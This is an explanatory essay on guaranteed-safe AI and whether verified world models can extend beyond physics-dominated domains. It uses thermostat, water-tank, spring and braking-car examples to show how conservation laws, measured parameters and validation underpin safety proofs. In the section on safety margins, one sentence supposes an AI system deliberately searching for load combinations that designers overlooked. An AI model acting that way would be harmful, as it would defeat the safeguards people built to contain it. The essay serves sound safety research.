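# Physical laws and trustworthy models: can guaranteed-safe AI reach beyond physics-dominated domains?

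## What a safety proof assumes about the world

Guaranteed-safe AI aims to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee about its effects, such as a mathematical proof that it will never cause a given kind of harm, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. The approach borrows from control engineering, where engineers already prove safety properties of machines such as autopilots, chemical-process regulators and train brakes. These proofs are about a model of the machine, and they apply to the machine itself only if the model is accurate enough. For aircraft, tanks and trains, engineers have good grounds to think it is, because the models rest on physical laws, measured quantities and long comparison with experience. An AI system that advises patients or trades on markets acts on people and institutions, and it is an open question whether anyone can build a model of those that deserves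 similar trust.

### A heater, a thermostat and a temperature band

A room heater with a thermostat is a simple example of the problem. Control engineers call the physical system they want to influence the "plant". Here it is the heater and the air in the room. The thermostat is the controller, the device that acts on the plant. *Cyber-Physical Specification Mismatches* (2018) describes the usual arrangement as a closed loop in which a sensor measures the plant, the controller computes a signal from the measurement, the signal changes the plant, and the sensor measures the change. To prove anything about the loop, engineers also need a specification, a formal statement of which behaviour is acceptable.

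RWTH Aachen University's *Thermostat with controller*, a small test problem for verification software, supplies numbers. The specification is that the temperature stays between 16 °C and 24 °C. The thermostat switches the heater off above 23 °C and on below 18 °C, and it works in cycles of half a second. The plant model consists of two equations for the rate at which the temperature T changes, in degrees per second:

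- heater on: dT/dt = −0.1T + 3
- heater off: dT/dt = −0.1T

The term −0.1T stands for heat that leaks into surroundings at 0 °C, and the 3 is the heater's contribution. (Real rooms are far slower. The quick one lets a ten-second run include both a switch-off and a switch-on.)

Delays could cause the system to violate the specification. If the temperature slips below 18 °C just after the thermostat has taken a reading, the heater stays off for another half second, and by the second equation the air cools to about 17.1 °C. If the signal takes a further half second to arrive, the low point is about 16.3 °C. On the warm side, the same two delays give a peak of about 23.7 °C. All of these values lie inside the band. Verification software does this kind of calculation for every temperature curve that the equations permit. The tools in the Aachen example, HyPro and SpaceEx, compute a "flowpipe",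 a region that encloses all the possible curves over the ten seconds. If the whole flowpipe lies between 16 °C and 24 °C, the specification holds in the model.

If someone opens a window, heat leaks out three times as fast, and the −0.1T term becomes −0.3T. Half a second after the missed reading, the air is at about 15.5 °C, which is below the band. Even if the heater then runs continuously, the room settles at 10 °C. The proof contains no mistake, but its equations no longer describe the room.

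### The parts of guaranteed-safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) extends this scheme to AI systems in general. It defines guaranteed-safe AI by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The strongest certificate is a formal proof, but a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation also counts. If neither is achievable, an estimate of such a bound counts too, provided it converges as the verifier uses more computing power.

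The safety specification corresponds to the temperature band, and the world model to the pair of heater equations. A plant model is a world model in which the thing acted on is a physical system. HyPro and SpaceEx are verifiers. The AI system corresponds to the thermostat. It is not one of the three components because Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers produce it. Even a neural network that nobody can interpret is admissible as long as the verifier can establish that it, or its output, meets the specification. The plant is not one of the components either. It corresponds to the world itself, or as much of the world as the AI system can affect.

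The definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should cover too much rather than too little. For a thermostat, air temperature is enough, but the AI examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give vary much more. When the task is translating software from one programming language into another, the world model needs only constraints on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can do. For a self-driving car, it includes models of other road users and of humans' preferences and objectives. For an AI system that plans climate interventions, it has to describe the climate under each intervention.

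Much of the AI field uses "world model" differently, to mean an internal simulator that a system learns from data such as video. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reports no consensus on what such a model fundamentally is. A learned simulator can serve as a world model in the sense of guaranteed-safe AI, but predicting well is not enough to qualify it. Zou's *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026) points out that a safety argument depends on stated assumptions, bounds on uncertainty and operating limits, and that these often remain outside the learned model.

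### Proofs with an "if" in front

Every proof of this kind shows that the specification holds if the world behaves according to the model. The computer scientist André Platzer has developed a logic that makes this condition explicit. A typical theorem in his *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) has the form P → [α]Q, where P describes the starting conditions, α is a program that combines the controller's steps with the differential equations of the physical system it controls, and Q is the specification. The formula means that if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every possible run of α. Proofs in this logic have covered robots that avoid obstacles, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, and in each of them α is a model of the real system.

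Platzer's teaching example is a ball dropped from a height H. He proves that it always stays between the ground and H, assuming, among other things, that it loses no speed when it bounces. Real balls do lose speed, which makes them bounce lower, so the conclusion is true of them too. But the proof does not establish this, because no real ball fits the model α. To make the same point, Platzer notes that if an engineer renames the file bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and runs the proof again, the software will still accept it, although this does not make any car safer.

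The renamed file lacks validation. Verification checks a design against a model, and validation checks the model against the world. In Platzer's words, the first shows that "the model was built right" and the second that "we built the right model". NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew out of the agency's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, has separate requirements for the two. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) notes that if a model fails to account for most of the real system's safe behaviour, the outcome of verification may have no bearing on whether the system is safe.

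The two activities also differ in when they can finish. An engineer can complete a proof before switching the machine on. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) argues that only measurements during operation can settle whether the model represents the environment faithfully. One response is to attach a monitor that compares each measurement with the model and switches control to a safe fallback when they do not match. A monitor on the thermostat would detect the open window, because the air would cool faster than −0.1T allows. However, it would not warm the room, and a monitor protects only systems that have a safe fallback.

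Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the dependence as a formula. In words, if the model satisfies the guarantee, and the assumptions linking the model to the real system and its surroundings are true, then the real system satisfies the guarantee. They extracted and labelled 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and monitoring published from 2014 to 2024. Modelling labels made up 53.8% of the total, and most of these concerned the choice of mathematical representation or the model's fidelity to the plant. Explicit assumptions about human behaviour were uncommon, at under 6%, partly because the survey excluded research on how people interact with such systems. Few of the proofs test any stated belief about people.

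### Six levels of world model

How much a guarantee is worth therefore depends on where the world model comes from. Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the options on a scale from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each would provide if someone carried it out successfully:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the way developers built the AI system.
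- Level 1: the world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, which represent what brings about what and how likely it is, and people test the system by checking that it gives enough credence to particular models made by humans.
- Level 3: the world model is a probabilistic causal model, or a distribution over several, that human experts in the field have audited in full.
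- Level 4: the world model comes with a formal verification that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, this time because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Accuracy alone ranks only at Level 1 because a model can predict accurately and still be unsafe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of research on learned simulators, concludes that predictive accuracy is not enough to infer a simulator's safety, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can also lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the system updates itself.

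Physical law enters at level 4. An abstraction leaves out detail, and it is sound if it allows everything the detailed system can do, even if it also allows things the detailed system cannot do. In the heater example, the rule "with the heater off, air between 18 °C and 19 °C cools by at most one degree in half a second" is cruder than the equation but is a sound abstraction of it, because the equation never gives a drop of more than about 0.93 degrees in that range. The rule would not be sound if the limit were half a degree. A specification that holds for everything a sound abstraction allows also holds for the detailed system, so a proof about the simple model transfers to the complicated one.

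At level 4 the detailed system is physics itself. Dalrymple and colleagues call this idea very ambitious, but they argue that the best current theories, though incomplete, appear to be completely accurate in certain domains. Effects of quantum gravity, for example, seem irrelevant to today's AI systems. A specification proved relative to those theories would therefore hold in reality, provided that it also forbids the AI system to move matters outside the domains where the theories are reliable. They see the immense amount of computation as the main obstacle, and suggest building in layers, as science does when it treats a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. They concede that a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe because they cannot deduce them from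 the laws. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still described world models with formal guarantees, including sound abstractions of physical law, as challenging to construct.

The other route to the top of the scale is for engineers to write the world model by hand, as they have done for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to produce models at level 4 or 5 and to make their assumptions clearest. They mention epidemic simulators alongside simulators from particle physics, but the epidemic example fits awkwardly because the course of an epidemic depends on how often people meet, which no physical law determines.

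"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" concedes that it may not be possible to write sufficiently accurate world models entirely by hand for AI systems that deal directly with very complex systems, such as human users, the world economy and sensitive ecosystems. In those cases, machine learning or some other automatic method has to produce the model. Most of the methods the paper discusses for this lead to level 2 or 3, with level 4 possible if the model passes further checks. Elsewhere the paper allows a single AI system to mix levels, with strong models of its engineering and weaker ones of its dealings with society, and notes that the rigour available for sensors will not be available for "social phenomena". The list of hard cases does not quite follow the line between physics and society, however, because it includes ecosystems, which obey the conservation of mass and energy throughout.

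### The claim in two parts

These concessions invite a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make themselves. It has a part about models and a part about scope.

One claim in the argument is that a world model of an economy, an institution or a person's behaviour lacks the basis that plant models have. No laws of society hold as strictly as the conservation of energy, quantities measured in one year or country may not keep their values in another, and validation on past behaviour may no longer hold once people react to the AI system. The conclusion is that guaranteed-safe AI must keep to physics-dominated domains, where physical dynamics almost entirely determine the outcomes that the specification mentions.

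The argument that safety guarantees cannot reach beyond physics-dominated domains combines a claim about models, that they are trustworthy only when based on physical laws, with a further premise, that a model without that basis cannot support a guarantee worth having. Someone could accept the claim about models and reject the further premise. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, for instance, that a world model might list the things a person could do without predicting which of them the person will do. They also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model at all. Someone else could dispute the claim about models by arguing that some social regularities are stable enough to base a model on.

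Whether physics dominates a domain also depends on the specification. A limit on the electric current through the heater is a matter of physics almost regardless of who is in the room, but keeping the temperature between 16 °C and 24 °C also depends on whether someone opens the window.

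## What conservation laws contribute to a plant model

The heater equations in the thermostat example calculate the change in temperature from the difference between the heat that enters and the heat that leaks out. Engineers model tanks, boilers and chemical reactors in the same way. They start from a conservation law, under which a quantity such as mass or energy changes only by what flows in or out. Then they add whatever else they need to derive an equation for the variable they want to control.

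### Writing a balance

The general recipe appears in a textbook chapter for chemical engineers by Skogestad (2009), *Process dynamics*. The engineer draws a boundary around part of the plant, chooses a quantity, and writes B for the amount of it inside the boundary. The balance equation is then

dB/dt = inflow − outflow + generation − loss

where every term on the right is an amount per second. For mass and energy, generation and loss are zero. For many other quantities they are not. A chemical reaction uses up one substance and makes another, so a balance for a single substance needs a term for the reaction. The choice of quantity depends on what the engineer wants to know: mass for a liquid level, energy for a temperature, a single substance for a concentration.

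For water in a tank, the mass balance is dm/dt = w_in − w_out, where m is the mass of water and the two flows are in kilograms per second. This equation holds for every tank, but it cannot be solved on its own because it contains neither the level nor a rule for the outflow. Hangos and Lakner (2014), in *Dynamic system modeling for control and diagnosis*, sort the missing pieces into constitutive equations, modelling assumptions, and initial and boundary conditions. Constitutive equations describe how materials and equipment behave, such as how fast water runs through an opening. Modelling assumptions record what the engineer neglects, such as evaporation. Initial conditions give the state of the plant at the start.

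The control engineer Åström, in *Fluid Dynamics Modeling*, completes the balance for a tank that drains through a hole near the bottom. He assumes constant density, so that volume can stand in for mass. Geometry links volume to level: in a tank with vertical walls, the volume is the floor area A times the level h. An energy balance for the escaping water gives its speed as √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the outflow is this speed times the area a of the hole. Together these give

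dh/dt = (q_in − a√(2gh)) / A

where q_in is the inflow in cubic metres per second. From the starting level and the inflow over time, a computer can now calculate the level at any later moment.

Some parts of this equation are more reliable than others. When the water level falls below the top of the hole, water flows through only part of the hole, and Åström has to replace the outflow formula, but the mass balance stays the same. Skogestad puts "volume balance" in quotation marks because volume, unlike mass, is not conserved in general. No physical law determines the size of the hole, so someone has to measure it.

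### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a tank has vertical walls and a floor area of 2 m². Its supply pipe delivers at most 0.01 m³ of water per second, and the inlet valve takes up to 5 seconds to close. The specification requires that the tank never overflow, so the engineer needs to know how far the level can still rise after the controller commands the valve to close.

In 5 seconds, at most 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 m³ of water can enter, and any outflow reduces the total. Spread over 2 m², this volume raises the level by at most 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 m, or 2.5 cm. A controller that gives the command while the level is still at least 2.5 cm below the rim therefore prevents an overflow. If it reads the level only every half second, it needs another 0.25 cm of margin.

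This calculation uses neither the outflow formula nor any knowledge of how the water moves. Water swirls and splashes as it fills a tank, and describing this fully would require the Navier–Stokes equations for the fluid's velocity at every point. Åström presents these equations in the same lecture as his three-line tank model. The bound does not need them because water that moves within the tank is still in the tank. The bound is also safe however the valve closes over the 5 seconds. If the flow falls steadily to zero, for example, the level rises only 1.25 cm.

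The bound assumes that there is no other inlet and that nothing flows back through the outlet. It also applies only to the average level, so a wave could spill over the rim while the average stayed below it. Finally, it assumes constant density. Heating water 2 m deep from 20 °C to 90 °C expands it by about 3.4%, so the level rises by nearly 7 cm with both valves shut, even though the mass of water has not changed. That rise is more than twice the safety margin.

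Verification software can apply this reasoning to more complicated designs. In a tank model from *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025), an outlet opens once the water reaches an alarm level. Below that level, the water rises by the inflow rate times the elapsed time. Above it, the water level changes by the difference between the inflow and outflow rates, times the elapsed time. The software searches for any period that starts with the water at or below the overflow level and ends with the water above it. There is none if the alarm level is below the overflow level and the outlet drains at least as fast as the inlet fills.

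Checks like this can find faults in real control code. *HyPLC* (2019) describes a tool that translates industrial controller code into a form that a theorem prover can analyse together with the equations of the plant. The test case was a small water-treatment plant with two tanks, each modelled by an equation that balances the flows through valves and a pump. Analysis with the prover showed that with both valves open, either tank could overflow or the first could run too low, depending on the ratio of the flow rates. The team changed the thresholds at which the controller acts, proved the corrected version safe, and translated it back into controller code. The balance equations made it possible to find the fault by calculation.

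### Proofs without a time limit

The 2.5 cm bound covers 5 seconds, but a specification usually has to hold for as long as the plant runs. One way to extend a bound is by induction, which means showing that the plant starts in a safe state and that each step from a safe state ends in a safe state. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer, 2014) uses a tank whose controller chooses a new flow at least once every ε seconds. If the level is x and the maximum is M, the controller may choose any rate of rise up to (M − x)/ε. However it picks a rate within this limit, the level after at most ε seconds is at most x + (M − x) = M, and the same argument applies to every later choice. For the 2 m² tank with the water 2 cm below the maximum and 10 seconds between decisions, the rule permits a net inflow of up to 0.004 m³ per second.

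For motion that is continuous, a conserved quantity can take the place of the individual steps. The harmonic oscillator, a mass m on a spring of stiffness k with no friction, is the standard example. If x is the distance from the resting position and v is the velocity, the spring makes the velocity change according to m·dv/dt = −kx. The total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

and its rate of change is v·(−kx) + kx·v = 0. The energy therefore never changes. Since neither term can be negative, the spring term can never exceed E, which means that the mass can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting position. A 2 kg mass on a spring of 50 newtons per metre, pulled out by 0.1 m and released, has an energy of 0.25 joules. It will never be more than 0.1 m away or move faster than 0.5 m per second. A simulation can check this only for a limited time and for one starting position after another. The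 energy argument covers all later times in the model, and one line of algebra serves for every starting position.

Friction does not make the proof harder. With a friction force of −cv, the rate of change of the energy becomes −cv², which is never positive, so the same limits still hold. An engineer can establish these limits without measuring c, because it is enough to know that friction never adds energy to the motion.

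Platzer (2011), in *The Structure of Differential Invariants and Differential Cut Elimination*, turns this kind of argument into a general rule for proofs about differential equations. A differential invariant is a property that holds at the start and whose rate of change, calculated from the equations, never points out of the region where it holds. The property must then hold at all times, which can be proved without solving the equations. For an oscillator with friction, one solution from Mathematica fills six lines with exponentials. Platzer's proof that ω²x² + v² never exceeds its starting limit, where ω is the frequency without friction, needs only a derivative and the observation that the result is not positive. Platzer and Tan (2019), in *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization*, justify avoiding solutions on the grounds that they are often much more complicated than the equations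 they solve.

The difficult part is finding a suitable property, and how it is written also matters. For the equation dx/dt = −x, the rule proves that x² stays at or below 25 but does not directly prove that x stays between −5 and 5, although the two statements are equivalent. Software can search for an invariant by trying a general formula with unknown coefficients, but the computing time grows very quickly. For the oscillator with friction, Platzer calculates that a general formula of sufficient degree leads to a logical problem with at least 128 quantifiers, and the time needed to solve such problems is doubly exponential in the number of variables. A physicist can skip the search because the expression ω²x² + v² is the oscillator's energy multiplied by 2/m.

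Control engineers use the same idea to prove that a system settles where they want it to. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive at every other nearby state, and never increases as the system moves, so a system that starts close to the desired state stays close. Energy is the natural candidate if it is lowest at the desired state. If it is not, *Port-Hamiltonian nonlinear systems* (van der Schaft, 2024) shows how to combine it with other conserved quantities. Researchers historically used this type of method to analyse the steady rotation of a rigid body.

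Van der Schaft also describes a property called passivity, which extends the energy argument to plants that receive energy from outside. A system is passive if its stored energy H has a lower limit and never rises faster than the surroundings supply power:

dH/dt ≤ power supplied

The power can be a force times a velocity, or a voltage times a current. If engineers join passive systems through connections that neither create nor destroy power, the combined system is also passive, and its stored energy is the sum of the stored energies of its parts. They can therefore prove the inequality separately for a motor, a spring and a circuit, and it will still hold for the machine they assemble this way, whereas most kinds of safety argument are harder to extend from the parts to the whole.

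This mathematics does not require H to be energy. *Port-Hamiltonian Systems Beyond Joules* (2026) reviews applications in which the equations keep the same form but H stands for something other than physical energy. If an economist wrote down such a function for a market and it never increased, the proofs would still hold. Physics adds a reason to expect that the inequality holds for a particular machine before anyone has collected data on it. Without that reason, someone has to establish the inequality in some other way.

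### What the laws supply

Conservation laws thus provide more than a convenient starting point for equations. They supply four things that make a plant model trustworthy:

- a short and complete list of state variables
- limits on what can happen at all
- validity outside the tested data
- indifference to being predicted

State variables summarise everything about a plant's past that matters for its future. Åström's rule for finding them is that "state variables describe storage". The tank stores water, so it needs one variable, the level. It doesn't matter whether the water reached 2 m by filling or draining. An oscillator needs two variables because, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Choice of State Variables* explains, it has two independent stores of energy, the moving mass and the stretched spring. The rule also shows when a model needs more variables. If the tank empties through a long pipe,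 the moving water in the pipe stores momentum, so Åström adds its velocity as a second variable. If temperature matters, the stored heat becomes another. Conservation can also show whether the list of flows is complete. If 50 litres have entered the tank, none have left through the outlet, and the level has risen by only 2 cm, which accounts for 40 litres, the engineer knows to look for a leak to explain the missing 10.

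The limits set by conservation laws apply to every controller, including a faulty or hostile one. No sequence of commands can raise the tank's level by more than the incoming water allows. Hangos and Lakner give the classic example, the first law of thermodynamics, which rules out a machine that creates energy. How useful a limit is depends on how much the plant stores and receives. The tank's limit is tight because a narrow pipe feeds a wide floor, so the level can rise only slowly. A litre of petrol, however, contains enough energy to lift a one-tonne car about 3 km, so conservation of energy is almost no help in predicting whether the car will stop before a pedestrian crossing. That depends on the brakes and the friction of the tyres, which engineers have to measure.

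Suppose engineers have recorded the tank only at levels between 0.5 m and 1.5 m. The mass balance still holds at 2.9 m and at inflows nobody has tried, while a curve fitted to the records may not. But other parts of the model may also fail outside the recorded range. If the tank narrows to 1 m² near the rim, the same 0.05 m³ raises the level there by 5 cm, so the bound of 2.5 cm would be wrong even though the mass balance would still be exact.

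Finally, the water level after the close command is the same whether or not anyone has calculated it, published it or acted on it. In the tank model of Hangos and Lakner, the only inputs are the valve positions, so the equation stays the same when an AI system replaces a human operator or a simple switch. Engineers can therefore study the plant under one controller and use the model to design another. However, a proof that the tank cannot overflow could change how people maintain it. If the maintenance crew services the valve less often because of the proof, the valve may come to need 8 seconds to close, and the water will then rise by up to 4 cm.

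## What has to be measured, even in physics

The 2.5 cm bound on the tank combines conservation of mass with three measured numbers: the floor area, the maximum inflow and the time the valve takes to close. Very few engineering models can be derived from the laws of physics alone, although people often describe plant models as derived "from first principles". For some plants, whether the design is safe depends on a measured number.

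### A car on two surfaces

A braking car is such a plant. At speed v, a car of mass m has kinetic energy ½mv², and on a level road friction has to absorb all of it before the car stops. The usual rule is that the friction force can reach μmg, where mg is the car's weight and μ, the coefficient of friction, is a number for the grip between tyre and road. Over a distance d, friction at this level absorbs μmg·d. Setting the two energies equal gives the shortest stopping distance:

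d = v²/(2μg)

The mass cancels out, and doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance on any surface. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) on dry asphalt, with μ = 0.8, the car needs about 57 m to stop. On ice, where μ can be as low as 0.1, it needs 459 m. Energy is conserved in both cases, but the car on the dry road stops just before a pedestrian crossing 60 m ahead, while the car on ice reaches it at 28 m/s.

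Even the form of the equation comes partly from experiment. Conservation of energy requires only that the kinetic energy be transferred or converted to another form. The rule that friction is proportional to weight came from measurements, and it is only approximately true for rubber tyres.

### Constitutive relations

The friction rule is a constitutive relation, a measured rule for how a particular material or component behaves. When engineers need more accuracy for tyres, they often use the "Magic Formula" of the Dutch engineer Hans Pacejka, which *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025) gives as

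y = D sin(C arctan(Bx − E(Bx − arctan(Bx))))

For braking, y is the braking force divided by the load on the tyre, and x is the slip, which is 0 when the wheel rolls freely and 1 when it locks. D is the peak of the curve, B sets its stiffness, C its shape and E its curvature. The formula's developers recommend C = 1.65 for braking. With that value, and with B = 10 and E = 0 for illustration, the force peaks at a slip of 0.14 and drops to about two thirds of the peak when the wheel locks. If the peak is 0.8, locked wheels would lengthen the stop from 57 m to about 88 m, which is one reason cars have anti-lock brakes. The recommended range for D on dry roads is 0.7 to 1.3, so even without ice the stopping distance could range from 35 m to 66 m.

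The sines and arctangents in the Magic Formula produce a curve of the right shape, but nobody derived them from the chemistry of rubber. *automodel* (2026), which presents a method for AI agents to find equations that fit measurements, describes the formula as purely empirical, with no intrinsic advantage over other formulas identified from data.

The parameters are specific to a tyre and its condition. *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (2026) lists two sets for one Nissan Leaf, which had Continental tyres at the front and Michelin tyres of the same size at the rear. *Extended Pacejka Tire Model for Enhanced Vehicle Stability Control* (2023) adds terms for inflation pressure and tread depth, because a tyre's behaviour changes as it loses air or wears.

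Measured relations are necessary even where physicists have an accurate equation. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the air flow around a wing, but its eddies range in size from metres to fractions of a millimetre, and calculating all of them for a whole aircraft takes too much computation. Engineers therefore average the equations over the eddies. This introduces new unknowns, the stresses that the eddies exert on the average flow, without enough equations to determine them. Engineers supply the missing relations with a formula called a turbulence closure. The standard k–ε model, a popular closure, has five constants that its developers adjusted to match experiments on simple flows.

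Designers of autopilots usually work one level higher still. They write the lift on a wing as ½ρv²S·C, where ρ is the density of the air, v is the airspeed, S is the wing's area and C is the lift coefficient. They look up C in a table of its values at different speeds and angles of the wing to the airflow. These values come from wind tunnels, computer simulations and test flights.

A plant model can therefore contain many fitted numbers and still support a useful proof, so fitting to data does not by itself disqualify a model of an economy or an institution. Engineers rely on the next tyre of the same type behaving much like the last one, on the same road and at the same pressure, whoever is driving. For a social model, the question is whether the fitted numbers keep their values when an AI system starts to act on them.

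### From measurements to a model

In engineering, "system identification" means estimating a model from recorded inputs and outputs. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) divides it into five steps: collecting data, choosing a class of models, selecting a structure within the class, estimating the parameters, and validating the result. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, describe the process as a loop, because an engineer whose model fails validation goes back to choose a different structure or design a better experiment.

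For the car, physics suggests the structure d = θv², where θ = 1/(2μg), so the engineer has to find only one number instead of a whole curve.

The next task is to excite the system, which means giving it inputs that bring out the behaviour of interest. Suppose a test driver brakes as hard as possible from 10, 15 and 20 m/s and stops after 6.6, 14.1 and 25.6 m. No single θ fits all three results exactly, since dividing each distance by v² gives 0.0660, 0.0627 and 0.0640. The method of least squares picks the θ for which the sum of the squared errors, Σ(d − θv²)², is smallest. Setting the derivative of this sum to zero gives

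θ = Σv²d / Σv⁴ = 14,072.5 / 220,625 ≈ 0.0638

which corresponds to μ ≈ 0.80. The fitted model misses the three measured distances by at most 0.25 m.

The engineer then tests the model on data not used in the fit, because a flexible enough formula can pass through any three points, including their measurement errors. The model predicts a stopping distance of 39.9 m from 25 m/s. A measured distance of 40.1 m would support the model, while 45 m would suggest that its structure is missing something, such as brakes losing force as they heat up.

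If all of these stops take place on dry asphalt, the model can pass every test and still be wrong by a factor of eight on ice. Schoukens and Ljung advise engineers to design experiments that cover the whole intended use of the model, and to avoid extrapolation "at all cost" unless physical insight describes what happens outside the tested range. In one of their examples, engineers shook a fighter aircraft's wing at its tip. The frequency and damping of one vibration changed with the strength of the shaking, because of friction and gaps in the bolted joint between the wing and a missile. A gentle test alone would have given the wrong frequency and damping for rough flight.

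Engineers sometimes choose the shape of a curve where the data do not determine it well. In *Model- and Acceleration-based Pursuit Controller for High-Performance Autonomous Racing* (2022), a team fitted the Magic Formula to cornering tests with a small racing car and capped two of its four parameters so that the curve would not bend back towards zero at large slip angles.

Models differ in how much they take from physics and how much from data. *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) distinguishes three main classes:

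- A white-box model comes from first principles and knowledge of the system's internal workings.
- A black-box model has a general structure, such as a neural network, that someone fits to inputs and outputs without regard to what is inside.
- A grey-box model combines the two.

The braking model is a grey box, and so is the draining-tank equation if someone estimates the size of the hole from recorded levels. Schoukens and Ljung use a finer scale, from "snow-white" to "pit-black", on which a physical model with a few unknown constants is "off-white". They report that industry greatly prefers physical models but often cannot afford to build them.

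One advantage of a grey box is that its parameters have a physical meaning. An engineer who obtains μ = 0.80 can compare it with published values, and one who obtains μ = 8 knows something has gone wrong. However, Schoukens and Ljung warn that a flaw in the physical part can corrupt the estimates. The equation for the car omits air resistance, for example, so the fitted μ includes the braking effect of the air as well as that of the tyres and is slightly too high. At low speed, where air resistance is weaker, the model would predict shorter stops than the car can achieve.

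### Bounds instead of best estimates

Least squares returns the single value that fits best, but a safety proof has to cover the worst value that could be the true one. Set-membership estimation keeps every value that the data do not rule out. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets for Control Dynamics via Set Membership* (2023) explains that the method is mainly for systems whose disturbances have a known limit. The paper defends this assumption with examples such as wind gusts, which are bounded in practice.

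Suppose each measured stopping distance is wrong by at most 0.3 m. The stop from 10 m/s then puts 100θ between 6.3 and 6.9, so θ is between 0.0630 and 0.0690. The stop from 15 m/s rules out values above 0.0640, and the stop from 20 m/s rules out those below 0.06325. The remaining range, 0.06325 to 0.0640, gives a μ between about 0.796 and 0.806 and a stopping distance from 30 m/s between 56.9 m and 57.6 m. A controller that always allows 57.6 m for a stop from that speed is safe for every θ in the range. For models with several unknown parameters, *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) shows how to narrow the set of possible values in the same way with linear programming. Each new measurement either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged.

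The method suits proofs because a guarantee that holds for every value consistent with the data also holds for the true value, provided the assumptions are correct. If the engineer had assumed errors of at most 0.2 m, the first stop would require a θ of at least 0.0640 and the second a θ of at most 0.0636. No value satisfies both, so the engineer would know that either the error limit or the structure was wrong. Often a false limit produces no contradiction, and the resulting range looks precise but leaves out the true value.

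*Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not require a strict limit on the noise. The random noise can be arbitrarily large, provided that large values are rare enough. The method returns a set that contains the true parameters with high probability, so the guarantee for the controller is also probabilistic.

### Safety margins

Engineers use safety margins to allow for what they do not know. If the friction coefficient μ is probably 0.8 but could be 0.7, a car that starts braking 66 m before the crossing instead of 57 m will stop in time either way. Structural engineers make a beam stronger than their calculations require, in case the steel has flaws, the load is larger than expected or the model is inaccurate.

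Better theory reduces how much a safety margin has to cover. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

A margin helps only if it is larger than the error, so someone has to know roughly how large the error can be. An extra 9 m of braking distance is not enough on ice. To cover ice, the car would have to start braking 459 m before every crossing, or slow to about 38 km/h so that it could stop within 57 m. In practice, designers would rather detect the ice or restrict where the car may drive.

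A safety margin that is enough for ordinary weather and traffic may not be enough against a person or an AI system that deliberately searches for a combination of loads the designers overlooked.

### Does known physics make measurement unnecessary?

The need for measured numbers might seem temporary. If physicists know the laws that govern the atoms in rubber and asphalt, a large enough computer could in principle calculate μ from them. At level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, a world model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law. To support this idea, they cite the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

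These laws are what Carroll calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity. It is an effective field theory, a kind of theory that specifies the energies and interaction strengths at which it applies. Physicists have tested it up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Experiments should already have found any unknown particle that could noticeably affect a tyre. Carroll does not claim that physics is nearly finished, or that scientists understand the theories needed at higher levels, such as materials or living things.

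*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) argues that current evidence leaves open whether anyone could write down a finite theory of what happens at the smallest distances. This is a problem for people who want a final theory on which everything else rests, but it hardly affects Carroll's claim, which concerns only everyday energies.

The more relevant dispute is about the steps from the Core Theory to engineering. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, reported widespread misunderstanding and scepticism about how fundamental physics and experimental data combine to produce engineering models in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024).

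On one view, physicists understand well how quantum field theory reduces to ordinary quantum mechanics and chemistry, and how these reduce to the mechanics of solids and fluids. Each step loses some accuracy, but physicists know what they are leaving out and why it is small. For example, they ignore the gravitational pull between molecules when calculating the freezing point of water because it is too weak to matter. *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) gives a general reason why such simplification works. At low energies, most details of the underlying theory stop mattering, and only a few parameters remain, such as the masses of the electron and the nuclei. That is why people can build bridges without studying the forces inside the proton, though the values of these few parameters still come from measurement.

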